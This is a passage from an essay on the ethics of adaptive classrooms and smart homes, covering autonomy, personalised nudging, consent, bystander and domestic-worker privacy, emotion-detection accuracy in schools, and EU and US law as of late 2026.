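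A teacher may want to know whose work the answer is, how much effort it took and what Nadia could do elsewhere, but a single mark can't show all three. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether students should sit exams with or without their extenders, and suggest that removing a tightly integrated one might be unethical. An exam in an ordinary room would show what Nadia can do without the adjustments, which matters if she will have to manage without them. But it wouldn't show that her earlier answers were unearned. Heath and Anderson note that many students procrastinate much more when they start college and lose their familiar supports, and that this is weak evidence of how they will work in other settings.

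Some teachers might give full credit when the room compensates for a difficulty, such as trouble concentrating, and less when it gives an ordinary pupil an advantage. Telakivi and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a neat line between compensation and enhancement, because human abilities have no clear normal range. They see this as a question of justice. If the room helps some pupils more than others, comparing their marks may be unfair even when each pupil has earned their own mark.

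Testing only what machines can't do is unlikely to solve the problem for long. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo warns that such tasks may run out sooner than people expect, and considers a future in which AI has every human skill. It would be more practical for the classroom to record which cues it gave. If Nadia solved the problem after one highlighted number, her teacher could reasonably treat the answer as hers. The teacher would have less reason to do so if the room had kept adding cues until only one option was left, because almost any pupil would then have got it right.

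## Does a home that anticipates wants strengthen or weaken autonomy?

Nadia's classroom could give her enough cues to reach the right answer without understanding it. Similarly, a home that anticipates wants could give people what they want before they have considered whether they are glad to want it. Autonomy means governing one's life by wishes and values one would accept on reflection, so a home that leaves people little occasion to reflect could weaken their autonomy even if it satisfies them completely. It could also strengthen their autonomy by helping them live by values they already hold.

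### Wanting, and wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie (a first-order desire) while wishing not to want it (a second-order desire). When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On his account, people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on.

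Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and has a second-order volition not to act on it, but he keeps giving in. The other may also be torn between taking the drug and staying clean, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Levine). A wanton may still reason very well about how to get the drug.

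Ben White, who also led the paper about Utto, asks in *Techno-Wantons* (2024) whether adaptive technology pushes its users towards this state. It might, because people often question a desire when something gets in its way, such as a queue, a price or another desire. Someone who has to walk to the shop for ice cream has ten minutes to reconsider, but loses that time if the home orders it as the craving begins.

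A home that anticipates wants seems unlikely to turn anyone into a complete wanton, though. A man who hasn't thought about his heating for years may still care a great deal about whether he is a patient father, and may have more time to think about it. The more realistic risk is that people become wantons about particular matters, such as food, shopping or how they spend their evenings, because the home handles these so smoothly that they stop having a view on them.

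### Eighteen takeaways

Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine someone who gives up takeaway meals to go on a diet. Their AI assistant has learned from their past behaviour, so it keeps telling them about special offers, shows them pictures of a favourite chicken dish and has a pizza delivered. Clowes and colleagues allow that the assistant may adjust in time, but a system that adjusts well can still do harm.

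Suppose Utto starts a diet (the numbers here are invented). Without a suggestion, he orders a takeaway on 10% of evenings. If his home suggests one just as he gets hungry, he accepts 60% of the time. The home makes the suggestion whenever it estimates that he is more than 50% likely to accept. Its first estimate, based on his old habits, is 90%. As he turns down some of the suggestions, the estimate falls to his actual rate of 60% and stays there, so the home keeps suggesting takeaways. Over 30 evenings he eats about 18 takeaways, compared with about three if the home had made no suggestions.

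The home's predictions are accurate, and Utto does want the food each time he accepts a suggestion. But the home has no data from evenings without a suggestion, so it can't detect that he would usually have cooked. Clowes and colleagues cite Sylvie Delacroix and Michael Veale's worry that smart technologies may produce self-fulfilling prophecies, coaxing people into fitting the system's model of them.

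At first Utto resembles the addict who hates his craving. If he stops caring about the diet after a year, he has become more like the wanton. The home can't distinguish the two cases, because he accepts 60% of its suggestions in both. To serve the second-order desire, the home would need information about the diet, and the simplest way to get it would be to let Utto enter it himself.

The home might also infer that Utto wants to eat less, and hide the takeaway apps without telling him. His desires would then match the ones he wants to have, but he might still lack the freedom Frankfurt had in mind. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt writes that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that this match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If Utto had asked the home to hide the apps, the match would be his own doing, as it is in the older arrangements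 that philosophers describe as an extended will.

### When the home knows best

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas introduced the term "technology paternalism" in 2006 for situations in which people must submit to what machines do automatically. They proposed that people should have a right to the last word. One example is a car that keeps beeping until the driver fastens the passenger seat belt, even if the seat holds only a bag of shopping.

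Human paternalism is somewhat flexible. A wife who thinks Utto should go to bed can see that he is on the phone to his sister and leave him alone. A home that dims the lights at half past ten does so every night unless somebody anticipated the exception, and there is nobody to argue with. The evidence on overriding also suggests that being able to overrule the home is of little use to people who don't notice that it has acted.

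*The Neural-Wave Quick Escape Manual 2036* (2026) explores this question through design fiction, in which researchers invent a future product to think through its consequences. The imaginary product, Neural-Wave, cares for people at home by inferring how they are doing. The paper concludes that such a system can end up enforcing "a standardized performance of wellness" and mistaking compliance for health. An older woman who knows that a long afternoon in her armchair will alert her daughter might get up and walk around. The home would record her as more active, even though she walked only to prevent the alert.

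*The Neural-Wave Quick Escape Manual 2036* is fiction, so it provides no evidence of how often such things happen, but its remedy is practical. It calls for more friction and for privacy that is physical rather than a setting. In a room without sensors, the occupant can be tired or bad-tempered without anyone drawing a conclusion.

### Nudges that adjust to one person

Paternalism can be quite open, like the seat belt alarm, but a nudge is often less obvious. Faraoni (2023) explains in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* that a nudge changes how options appear so that people predictably choose one of them more often, without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. In the usual example, a cafeteria owner puts the salad in front of the dessert.

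A cafeteria owner has to choose one arrangement for everyone. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 30 take the salad only if it comes first, 25 only if it is beside the main dishes, and 20 only if it is by the till. With one bowl of salad, the owner can influence 30 people at most. If the cafeteria could rearrange itself for each customer, the owner could influence 75. Daniel Susser, whom Faraoni cites, points out that online services already adapt to each user in this way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a system that continually observes how each person responds and changes what they see accordingly.

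A smart home comes close to the real-time rearrangement that Faraoni describes as impossible in the physical world. The lights, the order of Utto's tasks and the apps on his screen can change while he is deciding. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, writes that such systems "do not persuade so much as configure". Someone whose shopping app has become slow has no speaker or message to reject, as they would with a speech.

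Not every hidden influence is manipulation. Faraoni looks for two features, that the influence is hidden and that it exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Soft light that helps Utto relax may be hidden without exploiting anything. A holiday offer that arrives when the home knows he is exhausted has both features. Telling him how the system works removes only one of them, since people can know that they shop badly when tired and still do it. (Which of these techniques the law forbids is a separate question.)

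Neither Faraoni nor Cavalli measures how much stronger personalised nudges are in a home, and the effect may be smaller than they fear. But a continuous loop favours goals that give quick feedback, because, like Mozer's lighting controller, it learns best from them. Purchases give quicker feedback than improvements in Utto's health, so a vendor who sincerely wants both could still end up with a system that is much better at selling.

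### Surroundings that serve someone else

Hostile scaffolding, such as a casino's design, benefits someone else by exploiting people's reliance on their surroundings. Its victims usually still have standards by which they can object to it. A gambler who has lost the rent money, for example, may know that the casino worked against him.

Jan Slaby's *Mind Invasion* (2016) describes something harder to detect. Slaby objects that philosophers of emotion concentrate on people who use a resource, such as a musical instrument, to manage their own feelings. In many workplaces, by contrast, new employees get used to the emotional style of the place and come to feel as the company needs them to, sometimes against their earlier inclinations. Slaby calls this mind invasion, in contrast to mind extension.

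Utto works from home. Suppose his employer pays for the system and sets it to maximise his focused hours. It brightens the lights when he slows down and holds calls from friends until the evening. After two years he feels uneasy whenever he isn't working, and believes he has always been like that. If someone asks whether he wants to be the sort of person who wants to work this much, he says yes.

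By Frankfurt's standard, nothing is wrong. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* calls Frankfurt an "internalist" because he looks at whether the motives behind an action fit the person's higher-order attitudes. Other internalists replace second-order desires with value judgements, long-term plans or character traits. All these accounts have difficulty with a home that changes the higher-order attitudes as well as the motives.

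Everyone gets values from parents, friends and jobs, so Utto's attitude to work could be his own even if it came from outside him. A better test is whether he would still stand by it if he learned how it came about. He might, just as many people are grateful to a demanding teacher. But if he saw two years of lighting records next to his employer's targets and felt cheated, that would be a good reason to doubt that the attitude was his own.

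### Support that gives people more control

Defenders of smart homes can reply that nobody governs their life alone. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of autonomy free from all external influence "a philosophical fantasy", and proposes treating autonomy as a process that depends partly on surroundings. It would vary with the person and the context, on a scale from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination). Nobody knows how to measure where someone falls on this scale. The reply does show that a home isn't objectionable merely because it influences the people in it, but it leaves open which kinds of influence are objectionable.

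Autonomy doesn't require doing everything oneself, though people also confuse the two. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* follows the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci in defining autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's goals and values, and adds that a person can very willingly give up control. In a passage quoted in *Challenging "The Hands of Technology"*, the disability activist Javier Romañach, who had tetraplegia, writes from experience that someone may be unable to perform many tasks and still be fully able to make decisions. He blames the confusion between performing tasks and making decisions for putting people in institutions.

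Small devices can make a large difference to autonomy. *Welfare Technologies and Ageing Bodies* describes a woman named Emily whose toilet has a built-in washing function that lets her do an intimate task for herself. She now depends on the toilet, so she is no less dependent overall, but she may reasonably prefer this dependence.

People interviewed for *Strangers in the Room* (2020) thought smart devices could both weaken and strengthen autonomy. One felt that delegating to Alexa might restrict his freedom to choose his dinner or what to watch on television. Another worried that too much delegation would eliminate meaningful effort. A third said that a device that senses and responds could help people go on living independently. The paper suggests that they had different ideas of freedom. Negative liberty is freedom from interference, and positive liberty is the ability to control one's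 own life. A home that locks the front door at night for someone with dementia can reduce their negative liberty while increasing their positive liberty.

Romañach's argument fits a person who knows what they want and needs help carrying it out. *Challenging "The Hands of Technology"* points out that this model of technology as a prosthesis has limits for people with intellectual disabilities. Some of them need help deciding, and a system that helps someone decide can easily start deciding for them. Nadin and Naz (2021), in *Anticipation-driven Adaptive Architecture for Assisted Living*, suggest a useful aim for such cases. They argue that ageing weakens people's ability to anticipate, and that adaptive surroundings should stimulate independent action by engaging whatever ability remains. A home that took this approach might put the umbrella stand in view when rain is coming and let the occupant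 draw the conclusion.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark answers the fear that AI will make people stupid by arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. He says people need to get better at judging which outside resources to trust, and when. This is good advice for using a chatbot, because a person can read and check its answers, but it is harder to follow in an ambient smart environment, which would first have to become easier to notice, as Wheeler recommends.

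### A steadier home for autistic occupants

The most detailed proposal for restoring autonomy with a smart home concerns autistic people. *Attuning the World* starts from a theory that autistic people give unusually high weight to small differences between what they expect and what they sense. Slight noise then seems like something new to learn, and the world seems less stable than it does to others. Strict routines and repetitive movements, such as rocking or hand-flapping, can make the world more predictable.

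On this view, autistic people already build surroundings that suit them, and other people can help. Stephen, a ten-year-old in Boston, loved maps but was frightened of open spaces. The artist Wendy Jacob and her assistant unrolled long lines of pink and orange tape around the city and invited him to explore new places along them. The tape let him explore more of Boston without having to change who he was.

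A smart home could keep light, sound and smells within limits that a particular person finds comfortable. It could also alert them to changes, such as rain, that would otherwise come as a shock. *Attuning the World* sees the home's ability to learn as its main advantage over ordinary autism-friendly buildings, because autistic people differ too much for one design to suit them all. The paper also warns against making the home a "glass bubble" that cuts its occupant off from the world.

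*Attuning the World* presents less repetitive behaviour as a hoped-for benefit of steadier surroundings, but it also reports that many autistic people find such movements helpful, and criticises attempts to eliminate them. The proposal leaves this tension unresolved. Rocking less because the room is quieter may be a relief, but a home that treats rocking as a failure and keeps adjusting things until it stops may be serving relatives who find the rocking embarrassing. A sensor that counts movements can't distinguish these cases.

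The same problem arises with the suggestion that a home could broaden what an autistic person does, perhaps even contrary to their existing interests. That might open up new pleasures, or it might be ordinary paternalism. *Attuning the World* acknowledges that its ideas still need empirical research and leaves the final word to autistic people. Someone who doesn't speak therefore needs another way to refuse, such as a large switch or a picture card that returns the room to how it was.

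### Do people lose skills?

*Older Adults' Perspectives of Smart Technologies to Support Aging at Home* reports discussions in which older people in Australia worried that technological change would encourage laziness and weaken people's ability to think. These are opinions about society, not measurements, and studies of navigation and chatbots provide better evidence.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more lifetime experience of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more since the first test. This follow-up was very small, and the drivers chose how much to use satellite navigation, so something else about the heavy users might explain the result.

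In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that practising mathematics with a chatbot could harm exam results, depending on how the chatbot helped. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. They did 127% better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

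The result probably applies quite well to adaptive classrooms, where pupils are supposed to be acquiring a skill. But many of the tasks a home takes over, such as regulating the heating, involve skills that hardly anyone wants to practise. Others, such as tracking blood glucose all day, are beyond what the user could ever have done, so there is no skill to lose. The skills most likely to be lost are planning a day, tolerating boredom and noticing that one is stressed. The effect could be larger with a home that handles these all day than with a chatbot that a student closes at the end of a lesson, but nobody has measured it.

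A decline in ability doesn't always leave people worse off, either. In a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, Chalmers says that cars made people worse at walking and heating made them less used to the cold, yet both have mostly been good for people. *The ethics of extension* objects that Google's search engine, unlike roads, heating and books, belongs to a private company. The objection also applies to smart homes, because someone who has lost the habit of planning depends on the company that does it for them, and is in a poor position to bargain if the company doubles the subscription price.

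*Extended Intelligence* (2022) observes that people's performance drops sharply when they leave surroundings that suit them, and argues that the ability belonged to the person and the surroundings together. Zhao recognises that such a drop can occur with or without a loss of skill. So to detect a loss, researchers would have to test people's planning before they moved into an adaptive home, and again during a week with its automation switched off.

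### Practice needs a place that stays put

Forming a new habit is a different problem from keeping an old skill. Utto's home would sometimes obstruct his bad habits. *Are ambient smart environments sufficient for developing good habits?* accepts that such disruption may be useful but doubts that it is enough to form good ones. If Utto stops scrolling at midnight because his phone has become irritating, he hasn't necessarily acquired a habit of reading.

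The preprint therefore proposes adding stable "design-centred environments", where people can practise with effort and reflection. An armchair with a lamp and a shelf of books could be one. The home might make the phone less tempting, while the chair gives Utto the same opportunity to read every evening. He can see what the chair is for, ignore it if he likes and gradually find out what helps him read.

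Stability matters because people usually attach habits to cues. Someone who always stretches beside the same window still has that cue after a software update. If the home keeps moving the invitation to wherever it predicts the best response, Utto may stretch more often this month but have no stable cue for the habit. The preprint also argues that the combination would reduce the risk of technological paternalism, since people take part in the change and can reflect on it.

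This argument is theoretical, and no trial has compared the combination with a smart home alone. It also applies only where a habit is the goal. A person with severe memory loss may need a dispenser that releases the right pills every morning for the rest of their life, and it would be cruel to insist on effort and reflection. The argument is much stronger for Utto, who presumably hopes to cope with stress elsewhere too.

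### Three questions to ask of a home

A home can satisfy a passing want that conflicts with a deeper one, and it can also shape the deeper one, so no single question is enough to find every problem. We should find most of them if we ask whose goal a service pursues, whether the user would endorse the service if shown how it works, and whether the user can revise it. The answers may differ between services.

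| Service | Whose goal does it serve? | Would the user endorse it if shown? | Can the user revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping apps lock after ten, at Utto's request | His | Yes, he asked for it | Yes, if he can change the rule the next morning |
| Takeaway suggestions during his diet | His passing want, and the sellers' | Probably not, if he saw 18 meals against three | Only if he can tell the home about the diet |
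| Lights dim early because of his glucose readings | His health, if the inference is right | Unclear until someone shows him | Only if he knows why they dim |
| Friends' calls wait during focused hours | Largely his employer's | Perhaps, but the home may have shaped his answer | Only if his employer allows it |
| Steady light and sound for an autistic occupant | The occupant's, if comfort is the measure | The occupant has to judge | Yes, if the controls suit that person |

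The question about endorsement is the easiest to ask badly. Cavalli describes experiments at Lund University in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then handed them the photo of the other one. Most didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. If a home merely asks Utto whether he is happy with his evenings, he may defend whatever it has arranged. It would be better to show him what the home did and what he would probably have done otherwise. The home can estimate what he would have done only if it sometimes leaves him alone, for instance by making no suggestions on randomly chosen evenings.

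Utto must be able to change the home's goals as well as its individual actions, so he needs a way to tell it about the diet, not only to dismiss tonight's takeaway. A home that passes the first two questions can fail this third one for years without anyone noticing, because it keeps serving the goal he had when he moved in. Other occupants' autonomy matters too, since a service that Utto chose, understands and can alter may still keep his daughter's friends from reaching her.

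## Can people consent to a system they do not notice?

Utto's daughter never agreed to the filter that keeps her friends from reaching her, and her friends don't know it exists. Even Utto may have agreed to less than he thinks. Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person giving permission, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. It is valid only if people have the relevant information, understand it, agree voluntarily and can withdraw later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

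### No screen, no list and no final version

A website can at least show a permission request on the screen people are already looking at. An ambient home usually shows its request only once, in an app on the user's phone, months before it takes most of its actions. Visitors who arrive later are given nothing to read and can refuse only by telling their host. Consent is also harder to withdraw, because Utto is unlikely to look for the filter's off switch once he has forgotten the filter.

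Inference causes a different problem. Suppose a friend stays with Utto for a week and walks to the bathroom four times every night. The system might use data from the hallway motion sensor to infer a prostate problem that he has told nobody about. At most, he agreed to a motion sensor. The vendor couldn't have listed this inference in advance, because a learning system finds patterns that its designers never looked for. In *Smart technologies*, Hildebrandt connects manipulation with people's inability to foresee how systems profile them.

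A vendor could write that it "may infer information about your health", but the friend would learn almost nothing from this. A complete list of possible inferences would be too long for anyone to read. More detail therefore improves understanding only up to a point, and a disclosure for an ambient home probably passes that point quickly.

Updates can also change a system after people have agreed to it. Utto agrees in March to a system that dims the lights, and an October update lets it estimate his stress from his voice. If he has to accept the update to keep the heating working, he is hardly free to refuse.

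Requiring consent for every update would be too strict, though. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who relies on an app for facts about women's basketball. If the manufacturer fixes a bug that made some answers wrong, the user is unlikely to object, and the manufacturer would need to know who its users are to ask each of them personally. A security update may be urgent, and an app that isn't updated may stop working when the online services it depends on change.

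One reasonable rule would be to ask for consent again when an update adds a new sensor, kind of inference or goal. For repairs, notifying people would be enough. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a more accurate filter that has the same purpose as the old one but holds back different messages.

### Guests, children and domestic workers

Researchers call people "bystanders" when smart devices record them but they have little or no control over the devices. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) found 18 papers on homes with several users, five of which examined bystanders such as guests and nannies. In one of the 18 papers, Geeng and Roesner studied 18 participants and found that smart homes reproduced existing power relations, such as those between parents and children, because the people who ran the devices had access to more functions than everyone else.

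*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the privacy policies and screens of 49 apps, of which 36 could operate cameras and 27 could control door locks. At sign-up, no app explained how it would handle data about people without an account. Nineteen policies described sharing data with other users, usually members of the household, but most had no clear procedure for obtaining those people's consent. The account holder operated the few controls that existed for bystanders. One app let users submit health information about relatives if the user simply stated that the relatives had agreed.

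*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), a study of major brands' English-language policies, found that they mention bystanders mostly in obscure disclaimers, where vendors try to make device owners responsible for them. The policies gave owners almost no practical help in meeting that responsibility. A host who has never read the disclaimer may not know to warn visitors, but the vendor can still say that the host was responsible for doing so.

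How freely bystanders agree depends on what they would lose by refusing. A dinner guest can leave, but few would do so because of a smart speaker. A small child can't give valid consent, so the parents decide. But a child who was two when the parents installed the sensors will have views by age twelve about who may know when they get up at night. Parents could treat their decision as temporary and revisit it with the child over the years.

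Domestic workers are often worse off than guests, because the home is also their workplace and sometimes their only place to live. Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied smart homes in Jordan before and after the country passed a data protection law in 2023. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 new ones in 2025, including seven with domestic workers and seven with households that employed them. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, migrant domestic workers can't resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval.

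The law made people more aware of privacy, but some households also used it to justify monitoring, defending as legal the cameras they had previously defended as security. Albayaydh and colleagues call this a "compliance paradox". The law didn't clearly define how its protections applied inside private homes, and inspectors had little oversight there, so the head of the household decided what it meant. These interviews can't show how common this is or separate the law's effects from those of newer devices, but they suggest that a consent rule can make matters worse if the person asking for consent also controls the other person's passport.

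### Smart devices in domestic abuse

An abusive partner can use a smart home's ordinary functions to harass someone. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *"It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail"*, interviewed 20 people with first-hand or second-hand experience of abuse through connected devices. The interviews covered 39 instances, from hidden location trackers to harassment with thermostats and light bulbs. The study also identified 21 barriers to stopping the abuse. Victims struggled to prove that it was happening, and those who still lived with the abuser could do almost nothing about it.

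The researchers looked for people with this experience, so the study doesn't show how common such abuse is. But its findings show a weakness in consent given through an account. If the abuser set up the home, the vendor has the abuser's permission as account holder and will treat every command as legitimate. An abuser who has moved out may still hold the account and be able to turn off the heating from another city.

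A home that learns would make abuse even harder to prove. An ordinary lamp comes on at three in the morning only if someone switches it on, but in a learning home an abuser can blame the schedule, and the victim may wonder whether that is true. A log of who or what started each action would help, but only if the victim can read it without alerting the account holder. Removing the abuser's access may be dangerous while the couple still live together, and it may destroy evidence.

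### What classrooms have sensed

Developers of classroom systems have tried to measure pupils' attention from where they look, posture from body position, emotion from their faces and participation from their speech. Press reports in 2018 described a high school in Hangzhou, China, where cameras scanned the class every 30 seconds. Software classified pupils' facial expressions and sorted their behaviour into categories such as reading, writing and lying on the desk. One pupil told reporters that nobody dared to let their mind wander any more. A school may welcome this, though pupils can look attentive without learning.

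Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild*, measured how well software could recognise emotions in a real school. They recorded 137 eighth- and ninth-grade pupils playing a physics game in a computer lab, while observers noted what the pupils seemed to feel. They then used software to predict the observers' judgements, mainly from facial expressions.

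The researchers reported accuracy as the area under a curve, or AUC. For boredom, this is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen bored moment a higher boredom score than a randomly chosen moment of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The software scored 0.87 for delight and 0.82 for being off task, but it did worst on the states a teacher would most want to know about, scoring 0.65 for confusion, 0.63 for frustration and 0.61 for boredom.

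An AUC of 0.61 is compatible with software that catches 58% of bored pupils and wrongly flags 42% of the others. In a class of 30 with six bored pupils, it would flag three or four of the six, along with about ten who weren't bored. Models have improved greatly since 2015, and a current system would probably do better. But software trained on observers' judgements learns to match those judgements, and observers may mistake concentration for boredom. Higher accuracy also makes the consent problem more serious, because a more accurate system reveals more about a child's feelings.

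Speech analysis has had more encouraging results when it focused on the teacher. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,136 instructors in an online programming course. Software analysed what the instructors said and gave some of them private feedback on how often they built on students' contributions. Those who received feedback built on contributions 13% more often than the others. They were adults who could read the feedback and ignore it, so the trial provides little evidence about a room that quietly adjusts itself to children.

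### Why a pupil's agreement counts for less

Utto can decide not to buy a smart home, but Nadia has to go to school. Her parents may object to the sensors but have no other school nearby. She also depends on the people asking for permission, since they give her marks. Her age limits what she can understand, and her parents' consent is an imperfect substitute for her own because they may care more about her results than about whether she can daydream in private.

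A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tested facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils, whose guardians had consented. In 2019 the country's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros). It held that the consent was not valid because the pupils depended on the school, and that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively.

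A room with sensors also makes individual refusal difficult. Suppose that each of 25 families agrees with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28,$$

so about seven classes in ten would have at least one family that refuses. The school could then switch the system off for everyone, move the child to another room or ignore the refusal. Moving the child makes refusal costly, especially if the other room has no teacher. Some systems could filter out one pupil, but a camera has to recognise Nadia before the software can leave her out.

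Even useful records have this drawback. The list of cues would help a teacher judge how far an answer was Nadia's own, but it also shows in detail what she finds hard. The school might reasonably keep the list until the end of term, but it has no obvious reason to still have it when she applies for a job.

### If the records are part of a mind

The extended mind thesis seems to give people a stronger claim to privacy. Clowes and colleagues imagine that Otto replaces his notebook with notes stored online. If those notes are part of his mind, anyone who can open them can read some of his beliefs at any time. By the same reasoning, if an employee of Utto's vendor looked through the home's model of his week, it would be more like reading his thoughts than reading a file about him.

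The philosopher Orestis Palermos proposes that if a resource extends a person's mind, only that person should have access to it. Clowes and colleagues call this the "For My Eyes Only" principle and find it attractive but hard to apply. Some resources, such as Wikipedia, work well because many people can see them and correct errors. To follow the principle, a company would also have to find out which of its customers' records are part of their minds. It would have to study how each customer relies on those records, which is the kind of surveillance the principle was meant to prevent.

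Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company called Mass Analytica that anonymises its users' data, trains a system to predict how types of voters respond to influence, and then uses that system to influence the same users. The company could do this without knowing which thoughts belonged to whom.

Smart homes can record people other than their users, a problem that Otto's notebook mostly avoids. Suppose Utto's sister cries in his kitchen and the home stores this as a reason to keep his evening quiet. If the record is part of Utto's mind, it resembles a memory, and nobody has a right to inspect or erase another person's memories. But data protection law treats the record as information about the sister and may give her a claim to it. Taken literally, the mental privacy argument could protect the user at the expense of other people in the home.

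The case for strong data protection also doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. Most people think secretly reading someone's diary is a serious wrong, though they don't think the diary is part of the writer's mind. It is wrong because of how much the diary reveals and what the reader could do with it. The same reasoning applies to the gum readings from Utto's toothbrush, which wouldn't count as thoughts on any view. Clowes and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about access to online data remain even if such data only influence thinking from outside.

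The thesis may still be useful as a comparison. Clowes and colleagues point out that people would probably not knowingly let a company use their brain scans in products that might later manipulate them. Even someone who holds the embedded view can ask why people should accept the same use of a ten-year record of their moods.

### The law in December 2026

The main European and American rules each protect some people in a smart environment and leave out others.

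| Rule | What it provides | What or whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Rights to information, access and erasure, and limits on using personal data | Individuals' "purely personal or household activity" |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Private homes, unless they are also workplaces |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | A ban on techniques that seriously distort decisions and cause significant harm | Influence that is hidden but does little harm |
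| EU Data Act | Access to data from connected products, and a right to share it with other companies | Guests and others who neither own nor rent the product |
| US children's privacy rule (COPPA) | Parental consent for online services' collection of data from under-13s | Teenagers and adults |
| US education records law (FERPA) | Parents' access to school records and limits on disclosure | Much of the sensing itself, if it leaves no record |

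The GDPR's household exemption usually lets Utto run a camera in his living room without owing his visitors the duties that a company would. The exemption doesn't cover the vendor. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that it also didn't cover a man whose home security camera filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a family that films its cleaner, since employing someone is more than a household matter.

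A visitor therefore has rights against the vendor but may struggle to use them. Visitors have no account, so the vendor may not know which recordings include them, and they might have to supply a voice sample so that it can check. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using data. A vendor can often argue that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with Utto or has a legitimate interest in using them. Health data receive stricter protection, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. By that reasoning, records of the friend's walks to the bathroom could count as health data once the vendor uses them to infer an illness.

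The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that definition in its position of October 2026. But the Council wants to allow some uses of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards, and to require consent for fewer cookies. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents its position as simplification, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that it often makes data easier to use at the expense of data protection. The European Parliament had not settled its position by 22 October, so the existing GDPR still applied.

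The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the AI Act bans both the sale of emotion recognition systems for use in schools and workplaces and their use there. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that labels Nadia bored from her expression is banned, while a camera that only counts raised hands is not. A label such as "engaged" is harder to classify, and a school would be unwise to assume it is lawful. If Utto's employer supplied his home system and it inferred his emotions, the ban could apply in his home.

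The ban on manipulation is harder to apply to a home. It covers only subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, impair their ability to decide and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Independent gives the example of AI-driven designs that manipulate people into substantial financial commitments. Suggesting a takeaway at a weak moment would probably not qualify, even if it happened every night. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the bans but aren't legally binding.

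The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left these bans in place and added two more, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. It also set 2 December 2027 as the start date for duties on many high-risk systems, including emotion recognition where it remains legal and software that assesses pupils. Systems already on the market by then come under these duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A state school could therefore use an older assessment system for several more years before the full duties apply. A household that uses AI for private purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act, so it has none of a deployer's duties towards its guests.

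Breaking the bans can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, but responsibility is split among many national bodies. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported no known formal enforcement action by April 2026.

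The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets Utto obtain his thermostat's readings and pass them to a competitor of the vendor. It mostly doesn't give him the conclusions the vendor draws from them. This gap is serious in a home that learns, because those conclusions determine what the home does. His rights can also conflict with other people's privacy, since the readings show when his daughter came home. He can obtain data about someone else only on a valid ground under the GDPR.

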